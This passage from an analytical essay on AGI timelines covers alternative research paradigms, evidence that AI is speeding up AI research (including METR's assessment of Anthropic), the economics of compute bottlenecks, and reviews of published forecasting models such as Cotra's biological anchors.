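If the current approach falls short, AGI could still arrive by 2040 through a fundamentally different method. Several groups are working on such methods, and a few have raised about a billion dollars each. Their best results so far are in games, robotics and small simulations, which are very different from most paid cognitive work.

### World models and joint-embedding prediction

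A world model is an internal model of how an environment behaves, which an AI system can use to simulate actions before taking them. Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila all think AI needs one, according to Quanta Magazine. LeCun also thinks language models are a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI Labs, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

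His method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has to predict every leaf on every tree. A JEPA predicts only a compressed description of the frame. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small one with LeCun. An encoder turns each frame into a short list of numbers, and a predictor takes those numbers and an action and predicts the numbers for the next frame. The training minimises

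loss = prediction error + λ × penalty for lack of variety

Without the penalty, the encoder could give every frame the same numbers, making the predictions perfect but useless. This failure is called collapse. The penalty pushes the numbers towards a bell-shaped distribution, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and tries many sequences of actions in the predictor. It picks the sequence that should end closest to the goal, carries out the first few actions and plans again. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained vision models, but its tasks are simple, such as pushing a block into place.

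The most informative result of 2026 came from Meta, LeCun's former employer. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of robot video. Prediction error fell smoothly as compute grew, and a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the error of the larger ones well. In simulation, models needed about 10²⁰ FLOP of training to move the arm to a target and about 10²² to push an object towards one. On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%.

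The fitted curves also suggest that the models are close to the lowest error they can reach with their current training and data. Training them to predict further ahead lowered that minimum, much as changing the setup raised the ceilings in the reinforcement learning experiments.

LeCun's group also has a theorem about when the method works. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that one version of JEPA provably recovers the true variables behind its inputs, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a bell curve and the training data covers the possibilities evenly. In a test on a simulated two-joint arm, a model trained on evenly spread data accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. With data from goal-directed movements, the figure never exceeded 50%. This is a problem for a system meant to learn on the job,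 because a worker's experience is nearly all goal-directed.

*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in late October that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if other researchers confirm this, someone still has to build a system that uses that better picture to do professional work.

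AMI Labs itself has shown little. It had no product or research result of its own when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In September, its head of world models said it was in a "research and building phase", according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### Learning from continuing experience

David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of human data. He and Richard Sutton argued for this in a 2025 paper, which The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes. The agents they propose would adapt to an environment over months or years, using world models to predict what their actions will do.

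The best evidence for the idea is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. A network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, a search looked ahead to find better moves, and training adjusted the network to match the search's moves and the game's result. Repeating this made AlphaZero superhuman without any human games.

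Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to apply the same logic to knowledge in general. It raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation without an established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). The plan is still a proposal, supported by the earlier success of AlphaZero, which could play millions of games because it had the exact rules and a clear winner each time. Running a shop has no exact rules or clear winner, so Silver's agents would need a good reward signal for messy work. Finding one is also the hardest problem for reinforcement learning in the current approach.

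Sutton has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it knows. Ordinary neural networks are bad at this. In experiments Sutton helped run, a network learned a series of image-recognition tasks, and its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. The research team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least useful units so the network can keep learning. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with such ideas, but the published tests are much simpler than a job.

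Other researchers are changing how models store and use earlier text. In a transformer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Recurrent designs such as Mamba instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so the computation only doubles, but the summary has to leave out some information. Some developers already combine the two designs in one model.

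### Searching for programs

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, co-founded a company called Ndea to work on program synthesis. In program synthesis, a system gets a few examples of inputs and outputs and searches for a short program that turns each input into its output. A program that captures the rule works on new cases without thousands more examples.

The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 10¹⁷ programs of ten steps. Ndea's launch announcement in January 2025 set out a plan to have a neural network suggest which ones to try first, but did not present a working system.

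Related methods have produced results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has language models write and revise programs, and keeps the ones that score best. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. The Lean proofs of 2026 also came from neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules.

### Copying the brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that the cortex and a few related structures run a general learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply inborn drives that act as its reward signal. Someone who worked out the algorithm might build AGI with far less data and compute than language models use. This is only a proposal, and nobody has published such an algorithm. Byrnes himself studies how to make the resulting system safe, not how to build it. But if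 he is right, a small team could build AGI with no sign of it beforehand in compute trends.

Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain, without a theory of how it works, by scanning its neurons and connections and simulating them. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also isn't enough for an emulation, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986 and were still struggling to reproduce its behaviour decades later. An emulation would also have to cost no more to run than a person's wages. Whole-brain emulation is very unlikely to be the first route to AGI by 2040.

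### Alternatives that developers would absorb

Some of these ideas would probably become part of the current approach, as happened with reasoning. Early language models spent about the same computation on every token, and some critics thought AI would need a separate system for planning. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train the same kind of network to write out longer reasoning.

A rough way to classify a new idea is by whether developers could add it to their existing models or would have to start again. Better memory and some forms of continual learning could be additions. Program search already uses language models. World models are also becoming more like mainstream models. RoboJEPA's predictor is a transformer, and so is the world model in *Atlas* (2026), which World Labs expects to keep improving with more training compute. JEPA still has a different training objective,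 so it could be an addition or a replacement.

Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe continual learning and longer memory as evolutions of the current approach, and report a fairly broad consensus that AGI needs some of these. That is compatible with the 65% estimate above, which allowed for ordinary improvements. A forecaster who has already counted continual learning as an ordinary improvement shouldn't count it again as a different route.

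### How to date an idea nobody has had

Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm changes nearly impossible to predict. But a forecaster can still ask how often AI methods have changed and how long each new method took to reach the leading systems.

| Change of method | First paper | Use in leading systems | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks, which recognise patterns anywhere in an image | 1989 | 2012, AlexNet | 23 years |
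| The transformer | 2017 | 2018, the first GPT and Google's BERT | 1 year |
| Reasoning models | 2022, early papers on step-by-step reasoning | 2024, o1 | 2–3 years |

The choice of first paper is partly arbitrary. For example, the attention mechanism central to the transformer dates from 2014, and counting from then would make that lag four years.

Three changes in the 15 years from 2012 to 2026 is a rate of 20% a year. Most new methods won't be enough for AGI, and none of these three was enough by itself. If one in three future changes supplied whatever was still missing, the rate of useful discoveries would be about 7% a year. This is the hazard rate, h, the chance per year that someone finds the idea if nobody has found it yet. The lag, L, is the time from the idea to an AGI that uses it. Only ideas that arrive at least L years before the deadline count, so

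P = 1 − exp(−h(t − L))

where t is the number of years from the end of 2026 to the deadline. For the end of 2040, t is 14. With h at 7% and L at three years, the idea has 11 years to appear, and P is 1 − exp(−0.77), or 54%. For the end of 2030 it has only one year, and P is about 7%.

| Hazard rate, with a three-year lag | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
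| 2% a year | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| 7% a year | 7% | 34% | 54% |
| 15% a year | 14% | 59% | 81% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. With only three events, the underlying rate of change could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 50% a year. The "one in three" is also a guess. Applying it to that range gives about 2% to 17% a year, close to the range in the table. Someone unsure which row is right should average the probabilities, not the rates. Weighting the three rows equally gives 51% by 2040, while using their average rate of 8% gives 59%.

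The three-year lag may be too short. The transformer reached leading systems within about a year, but it hadn't produced AGI nine years after the first paper. With a nine-year lag, the 54% falls to 30%. But the right idea may already be in print, as convolutional networks were for 23 years before AlexNet. In that case, part of the lag has passed.

The calculation also assumes that only one idea is missing. A rate of 7% a year is about 25 times the yearly chance of AGI that Davidson's central prior gives after 70 years of failure. It therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks the field is already close. If AGI needs two new ideas and each useful discovery supplies one, the chance of getting both in 11 years is 18%.

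### Inherited chips and AI researchers

Convolutional networks were held back for more than two decades, partly because computers were too slow and image collections too small. A new method could use the data centres that companies built for language models, so developers wouldn't need to build its hardware first. Ineffable Intelligence is already doing this, with Nvidia's latest chips on Google's cloud service, as Stanciuc reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).

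Other approaches could be trained with far more compute than they have used so far. RoboJEPA's biggest training run used less than 10²³ FLOP, about 5,000 times less than Grok 4's. A method that needed 10²⁷ FLOP could train on Colossus 2 in about 20 days, if it ran as efficiently as language models do. This available compute is the main reason to expect a shorter lag than the transformer's. An idea that arrives in 2035 would also have much more compute available than one that arrives in 2027.

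Chips don't remove every delay. Some brain-inspired designs are better suited to other kinds of hardware, and data for language models is of limited use to a robot. An agent that learns from the real world also has to wait to see the effects of its actions.

AI may also make the discovery sooner. If AI assistance doubles the hazard rate from 7% to 14% at the end of 2029, the chance by 2040 rises from 54% to 74%. The two routes are therefore not independent, because the current approach could produce AI that is good enough at research to help find a different route, even if it never reaches AGI itself.

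### Whether scaling crowds out alternatives

The main counterargument is that the success of scaling draws people, money and chips away from other approaches. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left OpenAI to found a company that works on continual learning. According to The Decoder, he thinks this kind of fundamental research is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI.

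AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs have raised about $3 billion between them in these rounds, while the four largest technology companies plan to spend over $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone. But a new idea may not need much money at first, and $3 billion pays for many researchers. Tworek's departure also shows that people who can't pursue an idea inside a large company can sometimes find funding outside it.

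If crowding out halves the hazard rate to 3.5%, the chance by 2040 falls from 54% to 32%. The effect might not last, because Genewein and colleagues expect a paradigm change to come in response to the current paradigm reaching its limits. If the rate stayed at 3.5% until the end of 2031 and then returned to 7%, the chance would be 45%.

That recovery depends on money still being available when scaling disappoints. It might not be, since some investors back both scaling and other approaches. Nvidia, which earns most of its revenue from chips for data centres, has also invested in AMI Labs, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

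## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

AI might help someone find a new method, and it already helps developers improve the current one. They use models to write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this produces better models, those models can speed up the next round of research. Writers often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but two economists warn in a note for METR (2026) that people define the term very differently. The Indian Express, for example, uses it to mean an AI system that designs its own successor without human help. Feedback weaker than that could still bring AGI forward by years.

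### What makes the loop speed up or fade

Better software lets AI do more research, but each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research done per month. Each further doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.8 times as much research, done at twice the speed, and so takes 11% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the eleventh takes about five weeks. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research and takes 35% longer, so the first three take 4, 5.4 and 7.2 months.

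Nobody knows whether the true value is above or below 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 in 2025, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its improvement, but chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

A fading feedback loop could still produce a burst of progress when AI first takes over the research. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation in which r is 0.7 and compute doesn't grow, yet full automation produces 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year.

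By contrast, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential, because putting more agents on a problem leads to more repetition and waste. In the example above, doubling the number of agents would then produce less than twice as much research.

Other feedback loops could make up for weak returns in software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Progress in one research field helps others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors together lead to explosive growth within six years.

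### Trials, surveys and company data

A randomised trial is the best way to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

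The result says little about the tools of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own uplift.

METR ran a second trial later that year with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but neither result ruled out zero effect. Many developers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the true speed-up was larger.

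Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from AI companies and lacks random assignment. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in August 2025 said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work to AI. By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

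The newer figure comes from informal polls in the company's Slack chat. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's speed-up isn't the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

Output data avoid the problem of self-report but can exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that the increase still implies at least a twofold uplift for researchers. If code and the rest of a researcher's work contribute equally, so that output is the square root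 of their product, then eight times as much code with no more of anything else gives 2.8 times the output. If half the code is padding, output doubles. Kwa's own calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development Claude leads, a share that rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measures the public could follow. The company used its own models to rate the work, and humans still supervised what Claude led. If Claude had taken over 26% of the work without taking any human time and helped with nothing else, people could have finished everything about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also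 helps with work that people lead, or lower because some of the work it leads needs checking.

How much time OpenAI's agents save depends on how long it takes to check their work. As noted above, their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Say a task takes a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the researcher redoes every failure, the average time per task is 2.8 hours at the March success rate and 2.1 hours at the October one, so uplift rises from 1.07 to 1.4. But if checking takes an hour and a half, using the agent is slower than working alone, even at the October success rate.

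### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A company's progress can speed up less than its employees do, because it also depends on compute and on whatever AI can't help with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

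They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is METR's estimate that the growth rate of Anthropic's in-house capability index rose 1.9-fold. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it adds newer models that the company hadn't released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

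METR offers two explanations for that lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than the pace measured then, the 1.9 falls to 1.6. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

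The 1.9 also doesn't show what caused the change. METR is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other things probably played a large part in late 2025. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure in its forecasts.

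Faster AI progress had other possible explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and credited reasoning models for this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after Mythos, Todd thought explanations such as a larger model were more likely than a research feedback loop.

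Outsiders can't check how METR weighed these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI. Zvi regrets that it also includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

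Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, at least in private. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2 and treated a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, since METR and Anthropic were looking at much the same data.

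The result does deserve some extra weight because it surprised people who had no obvious reason to want it. Zvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance to a threefold acceleration in effective compute by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. A central estimate of 2 in 2026 is short of that threefold acceleration but well on the way to it.

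### Why experiments could hold research back

The main objection to expecting much more acceleration is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. AI could produce a hundred times as many ideas without increasing the number of chips available to test them.

Economists represent this with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine. With equal weights on research labour and experimental compute, it is

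research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute, so a hundred times the labour with the same compute gives ten times the output. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the same increase gives 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98 times the output, which is close to the limit of 2 that unlimited labour would approach.

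| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 times | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | 36 times | None |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would make compute a minor obstacle. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the leading models, so that the same compute is enough for fewer of them each year, gave an elasticity close to zero. The two estimates span nearly the whole range in the table, and four companies over a decade provide too little data to choose between them.

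The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A good researcher with little compute can choose tests more carefully, stop bad runs early and find bugs before they waste a week of chip time. AI could do this too. But some ideas fail only at large scale, as noted above, and careful thought can't replace the large tests needed to find those failures.

METR's result is indirect evidence about the elasticity. Suppose compute and better algorithms had each contributed half of Anthropic's progress. If overall progress doubled while training compute grew at its old rate, algorithms must have improved three times as fast as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone can't do that. Either labour replaces compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic also expanded its experiments faster than before, or progress didn't double. At the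 low end of METR's range, 1.3, algorithms would need to improve only 1.6 times as fast. Four times the labour would be enough, even with an elasticity of 0.5.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, assumes an elasticity of about 1. She estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the research labour because progress scales with the square root of labour. She raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the match depends on the assumed elasticity. With an elasticity of 2.6, tripling the pace would take only about six times the labour.

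Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the extra experiments caused much of the acceleration. He uses a formula with an elasticity of 1, in which research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With fixed compute, tripling output takes 7.4 times the labour. If the company also tripled its research compute relative to the earlier trend, three times the labour would be enough. He argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

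But Tadepalli's argument rests on an incentive rather than a measurement, and METR saw compute data that he didn't. METR also reported no sign of a bottleneck in experimental compute, training compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though it wasn't confident, having changed its view several times as new information came in. Even if Tadepalli has the share wrong, his point matters for 2040, because a speed-up that needs ever more experimental compute will weaken when compute growth slows.

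### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Compute also raises the threshold for a loop that keeps accelerating. With an elasticity of 1 and fixed compute, doubling AI labour raises research output by only 41%. If r is 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency needs 1.8 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 26% longer. The loop fades, although the same r produced an acceleration when compute didn't matter. Under these assumptions, r would have to be above 2 for the loop to keep accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, a software loop with fixed compute must eventually fade, whatever r is now.

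*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists, works through several simple models of this kind and concludes that AI is speeding up research, but not yet by enough to keep progress accelerating without more outside inputs.

METR's report doesn't refute that. A loop can double the pace of progress and then fade, just as the loop with r at 0.7 produced a burst in its first year. To show that the loop had passed the threshold, METR would need to see the pace keep rising without faster growth in compute or staff. It did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. That makes a self-sustaining loop more likely than it seemed when Cunningham and his co-authors wrote, but one year of data from one company isn't enough to establish it.

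Naam argues that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. At 80% success, the time horizon estimated from benchmarks is 33 times his figure for real research at OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from benchmark trends. If AI has trouble with most real research tasks longer than a few minutes, it is hard to see how it could be doing the work of ten researchers for each one employed.

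Part of the answer is that researchers don't need 80% reliability to benefit. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, who can split up tasks, catch errors and send work back. Agents that finish few long tasks alone can still save a lot of time this way. So METR could be right about Anthropic's pace and Naam could be right about autonomous work. If so, his critique is a reason to doubt that full automation of research is close, which matters a great deal for the fastest forecasts but less for whether AGI arrives by 2040.

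METR's report doesn't address Naam's point about messy work, because its estimate covers well-specified tasks. If AI mainly speeds up progress on things a computer can check, it could accelerate AI research for years without giving models much better judgement. Naam also wants Anthropic to publish the kind of task data that OpenAI publishes, which would allow a direct comparison.

### Adding uplift to a projection for 2040

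AI that speeds up AI research changes a 2040 forecast most where progress would otherwise be slow. The table uses the middle case of the earlier projection for a field whose time horizons are a thousand times shorter than in software. In that case, compute growth slows to 1.5 times a year after 2030, and half of the growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on compute. The table shows when the field would reach a working-year horizon at 80% success if AI then made algorithms improve faster by a constant factor.

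| Pace of algorithmic progress after 2030, relative to no extra AI help | Yearly growth in effective compute | Working-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 3.1 times | 2047 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3.8 times | 2044 |
| 2 times as fast | 6.2 times | Late 2040 |
| 3 times as fast | 12.6 times | Early 2038 |

A threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress would almost exactly offset the slowdown in compute growth. METR's central estimate implies roughly that speed-up for Anthropic in 2026, if AI caused all of it. But maintaining the same speed-up takes more AI labour every year, because ideas get harder to find and experimental compute is growing slowly. A more cautious assumption of a twofold speed-up in the 2030s puts the forecast date for AGI almost exactly on the 2040 deadline.

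A forecaster shouldn't apply the same multiplier to the recent four-month doubling time for software horizons, because that figure already includes whatever help AI gave in 2026. AI would have to help more than that to shorten the doubling time further.

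## Using published timeline models

Several forecasters have built models that estimate a date from compute and algorithms, and some of these models include AI's help with research. The date is often for a milestone other than AGI, and the most important input is often a guess. The date means little until the reader knows which milestone it refers to, which one or two inputs it mostly depends on, and what the model leaves out.

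### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, was the most influential timeline model of the early 2020s. It forecast transformative AI rather than AGI. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, then calculated when a developer could afford that much.

Cotra based the compute requirement on comparisons with biology, called anchors. In the main ones, a network does about as much computation per second as a human brain, and the compute needed to train it depends on how long it has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback takes a day instead of a second, each training example uses 86,400 times as much compute. Another anchor was all the computation animal brains performed during evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them.

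She then projected supply. Developers would spend more on training, hardware would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had used about 10²³ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude and Cotra's growth in effective compute at 3.6 times a year. At that constant rate, closing the gap takes

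12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

which gives 2042. Cotra's own median was about 2050, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

### The input that was wrong

Alexander compared Epoch AI data that John Crox compiled in 2025 with the assumptions behind Cotra's model and Davidson's later one. The first row of the middle column follows from the other two, and the last row repeats the calculation above.

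| | Cotra's and Davidson's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in physical compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to gain twelve orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

Correcting only the growth in physical compute would shorten the 22 years to 18. Correcting only algorithmic progress would shorten them to 13, so the algorithmic progress input accounts for most of the error.

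Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered that figure because researchers had been working directly on that narrow test, and she expected slower progress on a broader goal. Alexander thinks the study misled her because image classification was an easy problem with few gains left to find. Cotra had warned that, of the model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

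Her anchors attracted more criticism than her assumptions about algorithmic progress but affected the forecast less. Even a month spent improving the anchors would have helped less than a week spent on algorithms. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-like system with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

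The model was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, blamed this on its use of single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Trying several values would have shown how much the date depended on that input. The simple calculation gives 2042 if efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, 2036 if it doubles and 2033 if it triples.

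A commenter under the Astral Codex Ten review suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast, and that she would have adjusted something else if her figure for algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that she had used the only proper study available at the time, so she had little choice. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision included about five changes that shortened the timeline, and that none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. These changes show that the model had enough adjustable parts to produce other dates, but not that Cotra adjusted them to suit anyone.

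The corrected model is unproven for two reasons. The threefold gain from algorithms is the middle of the very wide range of estimates given earlier. And AGI hasn't arrived, so Alexander can only judge the corrected date against what forecasters believed in 2026.

### Adding research automation

Cotra's model did not account for AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model estimates the compute requirement in the same way, but divides software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of these tasks, which speeds up further progress. An important input is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of the tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. A small gap leads to a sudden acceleration, while a large one spreads it over years.

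Alexander reports that the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch's newer figures, so the corrected inputs moved the date by more than the feedback had.

Epoch's GATE model combines a similar calculation with a model of the economy, in which gains from automation help pay for more compute. *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which AI Futures Project introduces its own model, reports that GATE's median inputs produce an AGI date of 2034.

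### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model first estimates when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best researchers' judgement about which experiments to run, called research taste. An AI with both abilities is a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would rather rely on such AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

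The original version used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. This requires choosing how long a horizon is enough, and the authors disagreed widely. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, required three years at 80% reliability. His co-author Eli Lifland required about 125 years. Even going from one year to 125 years takes only seven doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes four months.

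The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo's settings, which made each doubling easier than the last, gave a date of 2029. Changing the trend to ordinary exponential growth, with everything else unchanged, moved the date to 2034.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two other methods that the group had added by August 2026. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecaster guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, then converts that revenue to a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past pattern that revenue grew about tenfold for every 15 points. This method takes account of a slowdown in capabilities, but revenue also depends on prices and on the compute a company sets aside for customers.

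The modellers' favourite method extrapolates how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Its main advantage is that the threshold for an Automated Coder is clearer. It's hard to say whether such a system needs a time horizon of one year or a hundred, but it must at least make coding many times faster.

### Working the uplift model

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this grows exponentially:

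months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

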